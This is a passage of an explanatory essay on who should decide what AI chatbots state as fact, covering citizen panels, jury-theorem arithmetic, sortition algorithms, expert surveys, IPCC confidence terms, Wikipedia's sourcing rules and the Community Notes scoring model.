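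Democrats and Republicans gained about equally, so people did not simply reject whatever contradicted their party. Using the same data, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) found in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* that the gains were similar for many groups of voters but slightly smaller for ethnic minorities and people in some income brackets. Neither lower trust in public deliberation nor differences in what people already knew explained the gap.

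These experiments don't show whether the panels were right. The researchers tested voters on claims in the panels' statements, so a voter could do well by reading carefully and believing the panel. If a panel had made a mistake that the researchers missed, voters who repeated it would have counted as better informed. The voters also answered soon after reading, and nobody checked what they remembered a month later.

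The subjects were also fairly easy, because few people are strongly emotionally attached to a view on corporate tax refunds. Gastil and colleagues expect the review to work best where false beliefs have not yet become ideological convictions. For some Americans, false beliefs about vaccines already have, although most of those who have heard the myths do not hold them firmly. Oregon's voters also knew that a panel of fellow citizens had written the page, and those with more faith in such discussions learned somewhat more from it. Someone who gets a flat answer from a chatbot would not know that a panel was involved unless the chatbot mentioned it.

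### Condorcet's jury theorem

A mathematical argument also supports trusting a panel of ordinary people. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than the individuals in it. His theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. It assumes that each member has the same chance of choosing the right answer and that members' mistakes are independent, so one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

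With three members who are each right 60% of the time, all three will be right in 21.6% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Exactly two will be right in another 43.2% (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, already better than any one member. For a panel of any odd size n whose members are each right with probability p, one adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right:

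P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. Even though each member is only a mediocre judge, the majority is right about 79% of the time with 15 members and about 98% of the time with 101.

By the same arithmetic, adding members makes a panel more accurate only if each member is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a panel of 15 is right 21% of the time and a panel of 101 just 2%.

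Nobody knows how likely an individual is to be right about most contested claims, and the chance could easily be below a half. In the vaccine poll reported by The Independent, only about 46% of the people who took a side (39 of every 85) thought the science was clear. If 101 such people voted without preparation, a majority would say the science was clear only about one time in five. The poll mixed facts with policy, so this is only an illustration. On a question like that, a panel's accuracy depends on what its members learn before they vote.

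### When everyone makes the same mistake

But a panel that learns together can also go wrong together. Its members hear the same witnesses, read the same briefing material and talk to one another, so their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the briefing is sound and each member is right 60% of the time. In the tenth, it misleads everyone, and each member is right only 40% of the time. The last column of this table shows the result:

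| Members | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Misleading briefing in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 88% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 90% |

A panel of 101 is now right about 88% of the time instead of 98%. Adding members cannot raise this above 90%, because a large panel almost always gets the tenth case wrong. The organisers might not notice the problem. If they tested people one at a time, they would find that each was right 58% of the time. Assuming that people make mistakes independently, they would then calculate that a panel of 101 should be right about 95% of the time.

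The casino panel shows that panel members' mistakes can be far from independent. Its 24 members worked from the same evidence, agreed on the wording together, and all accepted the wrong figure for the lottery. If each had independently had a 40% chance of accepting it, the chance of all 24 doing so would have been less than one in three billion.

Briefing a panel before it votes can still be worthwhile. If a sound briefing raises each member's accuracy from 60% to 80%, but one briefing in ten is misleading, a panel of 15 would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 79% if its members voted independently with no briefing. For a panel of 101, briefing would lower accuracy from 98% to about 90%. In practice the unbriefed panel would do worse than 98%, because people who have never met may still have picked up the same myth from the news or a chatbot.

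An organiser with a large budget should therefore spend some of it on separate briefings instead of more members. If three panels of 101 each had a different briefing, and the briefings failed independently, two or more of the panels would be right about 96% of the time. This works only if the teams preparing the briefings really are separate, which Oregon's experience suggests is difficult. In 2014, advocates wrote most of the claims that the panels started from. Some advocates appeared at more than one of the three reviews on genetically modified crops and food and hardly changed their presentations, so panels with different members heard much of the same evidence.

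### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have also consulted the public, though on different questions. In October 2023 Meta held a Community Forum on chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Ciesla's *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling* describes a weekend of discussion modelled on a deliberative poll, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A control group of 1,108 other people answered the surveys before and after the discussions but did not take part in them. If the two groups were alike at the start and only the participants changed their minds, the reason was probably the discussion rather than an outside influence such as a news story.

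Meta's design is stronger in this respect than most mini-publics. But its participants discussed how human a chatbot should seem, what users want from it, and whether it should give original answers at the risk of causing offence. These questions about how a chatbot should behave have no correct answers against which to check the participants' accuracy.

OpenAI's 2025 consultation was similar in that respect. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should respond to value-laden requests, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed some of the spec's wording.

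Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project came closer to questions of fact. Anthropic and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online tool that lets people write short statements and vote on each other's, then groups people who vote alike. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Polis identified two groups with different opinions, but they agreed on most statements. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles for training the experimental model mentioned earlier. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, and the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

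Several of the principles concern truth. Under three of them, a model should choose the response that "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion", give information that "reflects all sides of a situation", and choose the response that "least endorses misinformation". A model can follow all three on the minimum wage by describing the main studies and where they disagree. On vaccines and autism, how to follow them depends on whether the supposed link counts as one of the sides or as misinformation, and none of the 75 principles settles that. Anthropic could have asked the same 1,000 people, but they voted on Polis without hearing witnesses or studying evidence, so the result would have been an opinion poll.

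## Whom should the panel represent, and how large must it be?

When one model serves many countries, a panel that decides what it states as fact could represent the citizens of one country, the model's users, the people the claim affects or the relevant experts. Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on its principles, although people in many countries use Claude.

### Four possible populations

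A panel of one country's citizens is the easiest to organise, and that country's government could give the panel its powers and answer for its mistakes. Claims about the minimum wage would suit such a panel, since countries set their own. But it is hard to see why a panel of Americans should decide what a model tells Danes about vaccines.

The model's users have a good claim to a say because they read the answers. A company could also invite them cheaply, as it already has contact details for many of them. But the company would then control the list of names, and the population the panel represents would change whenever the company entered a new market. Wrong answers can also harm people who don't use the model. For example, a baby too young for vaccination can catch measles from a child whose parents refused the vaccine because they believed a wrong answer.

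The people a claim affects often have the most to lose, and they may know things that researchers miss. A restaurant owner knows whether she would respond to a higher minimum wage by cutting jobs or hours, and she and her staff have a stake in the verdict. Some claims, such as those about the origin of Covid-19, affect almost everyone.

Experts know the evidence, which matters most when a panel is deciding a question of fact, but not when it is deciding how much risk to accept. Someone also has to choose which field the experts come from, since a panel of epidemiologists might answer differently from a panel drawn from all doctors.

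Whom the panel should represent depends on the claim. Whether vaccines cause autism has the same answer in Denmark as in the United States, so the verdict should not depend on which population the panel represents. But countries can reasonably differ on how much nuclear risk to accept, and a chatbot could attribute each judgement to the country that made it.

### National models and separate baselines

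Some governments want national models, which would settle which population the panel for each model should represent. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) connects this to "epistemic sovereignty", the authority to define what counts as knowledge within a political community. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, called for sovereign national models in 2024 and 2025. Russia has begun drafting a ban on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Journalists have found that Russian models censor questions about Chinese politics as well as the war in Ukraine, and that Chinese models restrict discussion of Russian politics.

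Asmolov fears that even democracies could build models that produce "incompatible truths" and undermine the facts people share. This is a prediction, because his evidence comes mostly from authoritarian states and he acknowledges that it is partial.

National panels could cause the same problem without any censorship. If an American panel found that a link between vaccines and autism was still an open question and a Danish panel found the question settled, a company that followed both would tell people in the two countries different things about the same vaccines. It would be better to put a factual question to panels in several countries and, if they disagree, find out why before changing any model's answer, since one panel may have had a worse briefing.

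Asmolov would prefer models to give layered answers that separate verified facts from contested interpretations and show the assumptions behind each view. He calls the idea exploratory and largely untested. It could work well for the origin of SARS-CoV-2, but someone would still have to decide which claims belong in the verified layer.

### What a larger panel buys

If a group makes up 5% of the population, each randomly chosen panel member has a 95% chance of coming from outside it, so a panel of n people has nobody from the group with probability 0.95ⁿ. The panel needs 59 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the group.

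A small panel can also misrepresent how opinion is divided. For a random panel of n people, the margin of error that pollsters quote is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n). If the population is evenly split, the share of the panel on one side will fall within that margin of one half in 95% of draws.

| Members | Chance that a 5% group is missing | Margin on an evenly split opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (a Danish conference) | 49% | 26 points |
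| 24 (an Oregon review) | 29% | 20 points |
| 150 (a large citizens' assembly) | 0.05% | 8 points |
| 1,000 (an opinion poll) | almost zero | 3 points |

If half a country thought the virus came from a laboratory, a random panel of 14 could easily include as few as four or as many as ten people who thought so. A vote by that panel before any briefing would be a very poor estimate of national opinion.

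The margin of error hardly depends on the size of the population, so a panel of 150 would represent the whole world about as accurately as it would Denmark. But a world panel of that size would include only about six Americans and have roughly a one-in-ten chance of including a Dane. To get the 8-point margin within each of 190 countries, organisers would need 150 people from each, or 28,500 in all.

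A panel judging facts probably doesn't need 1,000 members. By the earlier jury-theorem arithmetic, organisers would do better to spend the money for extra members on separate briefings.

A body that judged claims for a chatbot would also need new panels continually. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies how to keep both the individual panels and all of them combined representative. A group that makes up 1% of the population can't expect a seat on every panel of 50, but it could have one on every second panel.

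### From invitations to a panel

The figures above apply only if everyone chosen takes part. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 2% to 5% of people are willing to when organisers contact them, and those people differ from the rest. Organisers therefore hold two lotteries. They invite a random sample of the population, then draw the panel at random from the pool of people who accept, within quotas such as 48 to 52 women out of 100.

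Most of the 2,004 people who registered for the 2025 Swiss Citizens' Assembly were men. A second lottery corrected the imbalance, according to the University of Zurich's *Composition*.

German municipalities keep the population registers, so the organisers of a national assembly have to choose municipalities before they can invite anyone. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) works out how many invitation letters each municipality should receive, using data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. Inviting people to a world panel would be much harder, because no register of the world's population exists.

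The second lottery has to give volunteers unequal chances to correct the skew in the pool. Suppose half of a population are graduates, and organisers invite 5,000 graduates and 5,000 non-graduates. If 6% of the graduates and 2% of the non-graduates accept, the pool has 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates. A panel of 100 with 50 from each group gives a graduate volunteer a one-in-six chance and a non-graduate volunteer a one-in-two chance. Of the people invited, 1% from each group end up on the panel, even though the volunteers' odds look unfair to the graduates.

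Flanigan and colleagues extend this to many traits at once by making each volunteer's chance of selection roughly inversely proportional to how likely that person was to volunteer. They have to estimate that likelihood from survey data, because organisers know little about the people who ignored the invitation. The correction also assumes that volunteers resemble non-volunteers with the same traits. That assumption could easily fail for a panel on vaccines, because people who distrust public institutions may throw the invitation away, whatever their age or education.

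### Exact quotas or equal chances?

A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas. If the panel must include someone under 25 and only one volunteer is that young, that volunteer is certain of a place. Another volunteer may have such a common combination of traits that their chance of selection is tiny. Organisers would have to give up some of the quotas to give everyone in the pool an equal chance.

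Computer scientists have proposed several compromises. The Leximin method makes the lowest chance of selection any volunteer has as high as possible. Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). Goldilocks tries to avoid both very low and very high chances.

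*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) adds a method called MaxEntropy, which makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. In principle, organisers could do this by drawing names at random until a panel met the quotas, but that would take far too long, so the paper provides a faster way to get the same result. This faster method produced a panel in 78 of 86 real lotteries, and the eight failures all had an unusually large number of traits to balance.

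They also compared how evenly each method treats volunteers. Legacy is an older method that the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, used to rely on. These are averages over 47 lotteries:

| Method | Lowest chance of any volunteer | Highest chance of any volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 2.1% | 87.6% |
| MaxEntropy | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% |

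The methods that most helped the volunteers least likely to be picked also raised the chances of those most likely to be picked. With every method, at least half the lotteries had a volunteer who was practically certain of a place. This could help anyone trying to plant a volunteer on the panel.

De Azevedo and Gölz then removed the quotas for one trait, such as age, and checked how often the panels met them anyway. Leximin and Goldilocks, as organisers normally run them, choose from a fairly short list of panels, and in many cases no panel on the list met the removed quotas. MaxEntropy did better because it can choose any valid panel. But no method can guarantee balance on a trait the organisers left out.

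### When members drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before the first meeting. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, looked at who dropped out of 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Dropout rates were higher among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with little education or less permanent housing. These are often the people organisers had trouble recruiting.

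Organisers usually have to choose alternates before they know who will be missing. Some select an entire duplicate panel. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, then choose the alternates who would best fill the likely gaps. In simulations where those risks were known exactly, a set of alternates half the size of the panel worked as well as having the whole pool on call. With the real dropouts from three US assemblies, no method was clearly best, partly because the estimated risks were quite inaccurate for two of them. The researchers had to discard most of their data because organisers had not all recorded the same traits.

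Protecting the quotas against dropouts also makes the lottery less equal. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) used data from six Australian assemblies and simulated dropouts to compare a lottery with nearly equal chances to one that could exclude some volunteers and guarantee places to others. The unequal lottery reduced the worst breach of a quota by 30% to 80% of that quota's upper limit, or three to eight seats for a group limited to ten.

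Organisers can also recruit replacements later. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a panel from the Manchester area whose organisers recruited seven new members partway through, using market research methods to target specific gaps. This is sensible, but it gives organisers more control over who joins than a lottery does.

### Sortition in a model's training

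A company could apply the same quotas to the people who rate a model's answers during training. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics and preferred answers.

The researchers set quotas for seven traits, including age, religion and education, so that the panel would match US adults. They then trained four versions of the same small Llama model, made by Meta. "Hard Panel" learned only from a panel of 145 raters drawn by the Leximin algorithm. "Soft Panel" learned from the whole pool, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection for the panel. For comparison, a third version learned from all raters equally, and a fourth learned from 230 raters whom PRISM's creators had marked as a representative US sample.

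To test them, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to write 40 questions for each of the 75 principles from Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project and to rank the answers by how well they fitted the principles. Hard Panel beat the model trained on all raters in 62% of comparisons and the one trained on the US sample in 58%. Soft Panel beat the all-raters model in only 52%. The order was the same for three model sizes.

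Sana and colleagues point out that they used one family of models and an automated judge, and that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Their panel matched US demographics, but only 56 of its 145 raters were based in the United States.

Hard Panel's lead over Soft Panel also casts doubt on whether representativeness explains the improvement. Soft Panel's training objective is the average of Hard Panel's over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so if representativeness were the cause, the two should do about equally well. The researchers trained on only one panel, so Hard Panel may have benefited from a lucky draw. Or it may have gained from repetition, since it was trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. The ranking stayed the same when they retrained Hard Panel for fewer steps, which makes repetition a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out luck.

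Even a reliable version of this method would be a poor way to set a factual baseline, because raters choose the answer they prefer without being briefed or hearing witnesses. If many people hold a false belief, a representative sample of raters will train the model to reflect that belief more faithfully than an unrepresentative sample would.

### Should quotas cover beliefs?

Organisers often hope that a panel with a mix of ages, regions and education levels will also have a mix of opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues tested this on climate change in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026). They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool of volunteers, drew 250 panels of 40 under each set of quotas, and compared the panels' concern about the climate with the pool's. An error of 10% means that four of the 40 members would have to be replaced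 for the panel to match the pool.

| Quotas on | Average error in climate concern |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a simple random draw) | 9.4% |
| Seven demographic traits | 9.5% |
| Demographic traits and political party | 9.1% |
| Demographic traits, party and climate concern | 3.5% |

Demographic quotas did not help, and adding party to the quotas barely did, even though party and climate concern were moderately related. This is one issue in one country, but demographic quotas could also fail to capture the spread of beliefs about vaccines or the minimum wage. An organiser who wants a spread of beliefs should ask candidates about their beliefs directly.

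People also seem to want members who share their views. Kalayci and colleagues asked respondents which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Shared politics mattered more than any demographic trait, as did shared concern about the climate when the assembly was on that subject. The Manchester panel had quotas for both, although assemblies have seldom selected members by their political views.

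The case for such quotas is strong on nuclear power, because the panel must partly decide how much risk people will accept, and its members should differ on that as the public does. The case is weaker on vaccines and autism, because the number of people who believe in a link has no bearing on whether it exists. Volunteers could also lie about their beliefs to get a seat. Still, a panel with no vaccine doubters would be easy to dismiss, and its members might not press witnesses on the doubters' best arguments.

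A reasonable compromise is to choose a panel whose beliefs are spread as the public's are, record each member's belief before the briefing, and publish how the members who started on each side voted. If members mostly vote for what they already believed, the verdict is little more than a small opinion poll, and no AI model should state it as fact. The verdict deserves more weight if many doubters change their minds after questioning the witnesses, provided that the briefing was sound.

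## Can expert surveys, assessment reports or crowd ratings do the job instead?

A panel takes months to organise and can judge only a few claims. An AI company could instead survey experts, rely on reports in which scientists have weighed the evidence, or borrow the methods of crowd-run systems such as Wikipedia. Each of these has covered far more claims or involved far more people than any panel has.

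### Asking thousands of scientists

Surveys of scientists often get replies from only 7% to 25% of the people contacted. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, tried to raise the response rate by asking for only ten seconds of each scientist's time. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Nearly every email came from an academic at the scientist's own institution. Each linked to a single statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes Covid-19, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

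About 34% replied, and 93.2% of those agreed. That seems low for a claim hardly any scientist disputes, and the wording was probably part of the reason. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. The team later asked scientists there whether "scientific evidence shows" that a virus causes Covid-19, and over 99% of the 143 who replied said yes. Some may have read the original statement as a philosophical puzzle about doubt, since the colleague who sent it had introduced herself as a philosopher.

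Vickers and colleagues therefore suggest using the result as a benchmark. If a settled claim gets about 93% agreement with this wording, a similar score for "vaccines do not cause autism" would indicate that scientists consider that settled too. If a company had instead required 95% agreement, its chatbot would have described the cause of Covid-19 as an open question.

The scientists who didn't reply may have been more doubtful. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 replies but only about 89% among the remaining 2,302. If slower repliers tend to be more doubtful, agreement among all 20,085 scientists is lower than among those who replied. The survey deliberately used an easy claim, so it provides little evidence about how the method would handle a hard one. Physicists agreed about as often as everyone else that a virus causes Covid-19, but on a specialised question most of them would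 only be repeating what they had heard.

A survey of specialists avoids that problem but gets fewer answers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, asked experts where SARS-CoV-2 came from and received 168 replies, a response rate of about 15%. On average, the respondents put the chance of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. A chatbot could usefully report these numbers with their source, but they don't settle the question, because the evidence from China is still missing.

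The Durham-based network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists, so it could test a new claim within weeks. Nobody could easily bribe or pressure that many people. But changing a phrase in the statement moved the result in Argentina by more than 20 points, so whoever writes the statement has a lot of influence. A citizen panel could check that the statement scientists vote on is the one the public is arguing about.

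### What economists' answers tell a model to say

The University of Chicago's Clark Center surveys fewer people but asks them more. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, it regularly polls over 80 prominent economists in the United States and Europe. They answer under their own names and can add a comment. Three of its US polls were about raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour:

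| Poll | Claim | Agree | Disagree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $9 would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 34% | 32% | 24% |
| 2015 | $15 by 2020 would make low-wage employment "substantially lower" | 26% | 24% | nearly 40% |
| 2021 | $15 would lower low-wage employment "in many states" | 45% | 14% | 33% |

The first row comes from the Clark Center. The second combines the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* with Chicago Booth's *What economists think about a $15 minimum wage*. The third comes from *Bloomberg Article Misleads by Omitting Key Detail about Economists Surveyed* (2021), published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group. It criticised a news report for giving the 45% who agreed but not the 14% who disagreed. FEE calculated that 76% of those who took a side expected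 job losses. The 45% and 76% figures are both correct but give different impressions, so a chatbot should report all three columns.

More economists agreed in 2021 than in 2015 partly because the claim had become weaker. In the Clark Center's 2015 poll, Richard Schmalensee of MIT commented, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." In the 2021 poll, his colleague Abhijit Banerjee asked how to vote if wages doubled and employment fell by 1%. The center has since used only two words for the size of an effect, "measurable" when its direction is clear and "substantial" when it is large enough to matter.

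The choice of economists also affects the result. In spring 2026 the Employment Policies Institute, which campaigns against large minimum-wage increases, surveyed 166 economists, most of them academics specialising in labour. The Washington Stand's *Survey of Economists Finds Solid Opposition to Huge Minimum Wage Hikes* (2026) reports that 74% thought a $15 minimum would cost young, entry-level workers jobs, far more than the 45% in the 2021 poll, even though inflation had made $15 worth less by then. The institute's sample may be more expert on wages than the Clark Center's, or economists who dislike minimum wages may have been keener to answer, and the percentages alone can't show which explanation is right.

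Counting studies instead of economists doesn't help much. UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026) describes a review by the economists David Neumark and Peter Shirley, which found that most US studies from the early 1990s to 2021 show that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours higher minimums, says 90% of high-quality studies find no meaningful increase in unemployment. The two counts use different tests of quality, and a small job loss can count as a reduction in one but not as meaningful in the other. Both sides are still publishing new papers, according to City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026).

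The size of a minimum-wage increase explains some of the disagreement. The economists Jeffrey Clemens and Michael Strain estimate that relatively large increases reduced employment among low-skilled people by just over 2.5 percentage points, while the average effect of small ones was close to zero. A chatbot could therefore say that small increases appear to eliminate few jobs, that large ones probably eliminate more, and that prominent economists split almost evenly in 2013 over a rise to $9. It should not say economists agree that minimum-wage increases reduce employment, or that they agree the increases don't.

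A poll like this is quick, and publishing the votes lets anyone check how each economist answered. But the economists never have to respond to one another. Neumark and his critics can go on counting studies differently for decades, whereas a science court would make them compare their lists of studies.

### How the IPCC words its confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research for governments, has its authors discuss the evidence instead of voting on it. They then describe how sure they are in standard terms. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines these terms.

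The authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement should both raise the level. If the authors can also estimate a probability, they use words with fixed ranges:

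| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A finding can have both a likelihood label and a confidence label. For example, an IPCC report stated with high confidence that a major system of Atlantic currents was "very unlikely" to collapse this century under the scenarios considered. "Very unlikely" means a probability of 10% or less, and "high confidence" means that the authors thought they had good grounds for that estimate.

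Two of the rules would be useful for chatbots. One is that authors may state a finding as fact, with no qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming. The IPCC did this in 2021 when it said it was "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. The other is that authors should not use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. A chatbot would break this rule if it gave a laboratory escape a 50% chance because the evidence was missing.

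Applied to the four test claims, the method might give these results, although a real team of authors could rate them differently:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines do not cause autism | Robust | High | State it as fact |
| A moderate minimum wage rise costs few jobs | Medium to robust | Medium | Give both ratings and separate small rises from large ones |
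| SARS-CoV-2 escaped from a laboratory | Limited | Low | Explain what is missing and give no probability of its own |
| Nuclear power is safe | Not a purely factual claim | Not a purely factual claim | Rate the accident estimates only |

IPCC authors don't always follow the guidance. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed them for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022) and found that 81% of physical scientists used it always or very frequently, compared with about half of social scientists and engineers. Respondents also gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood word when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", though the word is supposed to have one meaning. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* (2020) describes similar criticism of an earlier report and notes that the distinctions between the scales remained unclear. A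 chatbot should give the numbers as well as the words, because if the people who write the reports disagree about what the words mean, ordinary users will too.

In their guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Organisers of citizen panels could do the same at no cost.

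The IPCC has more formal legitimacy than any survey, because governments nominate experts and approve the summary of each report line by line. Scientists can veto changes to the summary that don't reflect the evidence. But producing a report takes years. The first draft of one volume of the next report was out for expert review from August to October 2026, with more rounds to follow (IPCC, 2026). A chatbot has to answer questions about a new study on the day it comes out. The IPCC also avoids telling governments what to do, so it leaves open how much climate risk people should accept, a question a citizen panel could consider.

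### The proposal for NeurIPS

Users also ask chatbots about AI itself, and AI companies have an obvious stake in those answers. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, should build agreement among AI researchers in roughly the way the IPCC does for climate. He suggests three cheap trials: a year-round working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

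His two examples of suitable questions are which tests of AI models are good enough for laws to rely on and how to decide which models a law should cover. President Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good sign of risk. Both questions are technical enough for researchers to make progress on.

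Bommasani expects people to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people with opposing views can still agree on how to measure something. He also admits that seeking consensus may lead authors to neglect extreme outcomes, which critics say has happened at the IPCC. AI experts disagree most about such outcomes.

Industry influence is a bigger worry. AI companies fund NeurIPS, and many of its attendees and leaders work for them. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest can manage this, as they do when the conference reviews papers. That comparison is a little optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to somebody else, while a large part of the field has an interest in how governments regulate AI. A panel of citizens who question the researchers in public would be less exposed to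 that pressure.

A scientific panel on AI set up by the United Nations released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from the economy to human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Waiting for consensus before publishing would make that problem worse, so an assessment body should also report what researchers still disagree about.

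### Wikipedia's rules on sources and weight

Wikipedia's volunteers have been deciding what to state as fact for over 20 years, and their rules address the question more directly than those of any AI company. Under these rules, editors should state uncontested facts from reliable sources in the encyclopedia's own voice, attribute opinions to whoever holds them, and not present seriously contested claims as facts. They should also not make a fact sound like someone's opinion, as in "According to NASA, astronauts landed on the Moon."

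When sources disagree, editors follow the rule of due weight and give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The rule explicitly excludes how common a view is among the general public, so it resolves the ambiguity in OpenAI's phrase about "acceptance". A poll in which half of Americans doubt vaccines would therefore not change the article on vaccines and autism, although an editor could cite the poll in a section on public opinion.

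The answer then depends on which sources count as reliable. For medical claims, Wikipedia prefers reviews of many studies and the guidelines of major health bodies to single studies and news reports. The CDC's new page on autism poses a problem for this rule because the CDC is a major health body. But editors judge whether a source is reliable for a particular claim, so they can trust the agency's figures on measles cases and still give its autism page little weight against 31 studies. Commercial ratings don't allow this distinction because they cover whole websites.

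Wikipedia's results are good but not perfect. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check 42 science articles and found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in the Encyclopaedia Britannica. That comparison is old and didn't cover politically disputed topics. Wikipedia's editors have argued for years about which sources to use on the origin of SARS-CoV-2 and how to describe the theory that it came from a laboratory. Anyone can read those arguments, unlike the discussions inside an AI company.

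Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, most of them men, and don't represent its readers. The most persistent editors have the most influence. The site is vulnerable to organised groups with time to spare, although other editors can see and reverse their changes. A panel chosen by lot could review a disputed article without having taken part in the dispute. Using panels to review the thousands of articles that nobody disputes would only cause delay.

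### How Community Notes scores a note

On the social network X, volunteers can write short notes that correct or add context to a post. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X looks for notes that people with different views agree are helpful. If it chose the notes with the highest average rating, the larger political side could always decide which ones appear.

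A program does this by trying to predict every rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the same for every rating. The rater term iᵤ is higher for people who like most notes, and the note term iₙ is higher for notes that people like whatever their views. The last part, fᵤ × fₙ, measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The program infers viewpoints from who tends to rate the same notes alike, without data on who is on the left or right. It chooses all the terms to make its predictions as accurate as possible, with a penalty for large values. X normally shows a note if iₙ reaches about 0.4.

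Suppose 80 raters have viewpoint +1 and 20 have viewpoint −1. To keep the example simple, let μ be 0.2, let every rater term be zero and ignore the penalty. All 80 people on the larger side rate the first note helpful, and all 20 on the other side rate it unhelpful. The model then needs:

- 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 for the larger side
- 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 for the smaller side

Adding the two lines gives iₙ = 0.3, so X doesn't show the note. If three-quarters of each side find a second note helpful, its ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so fₙ is zero and iₙ is 0.55.

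| Note | Larger side | Smaller side | Average rating | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% helpful | 0% helpful | 0.80 | 0.30 | No |
| Second | 75% helpful | 75% helpful | 0.75 | 0.55 | Yes |

The first note fails despite its higher average. In this simplified model, another 1,000 supporters from the larger side would not change that. This makes it hard for one political side to control the system by outnumbering the other. X also publishes the code and the ratings so outsiders can check them.

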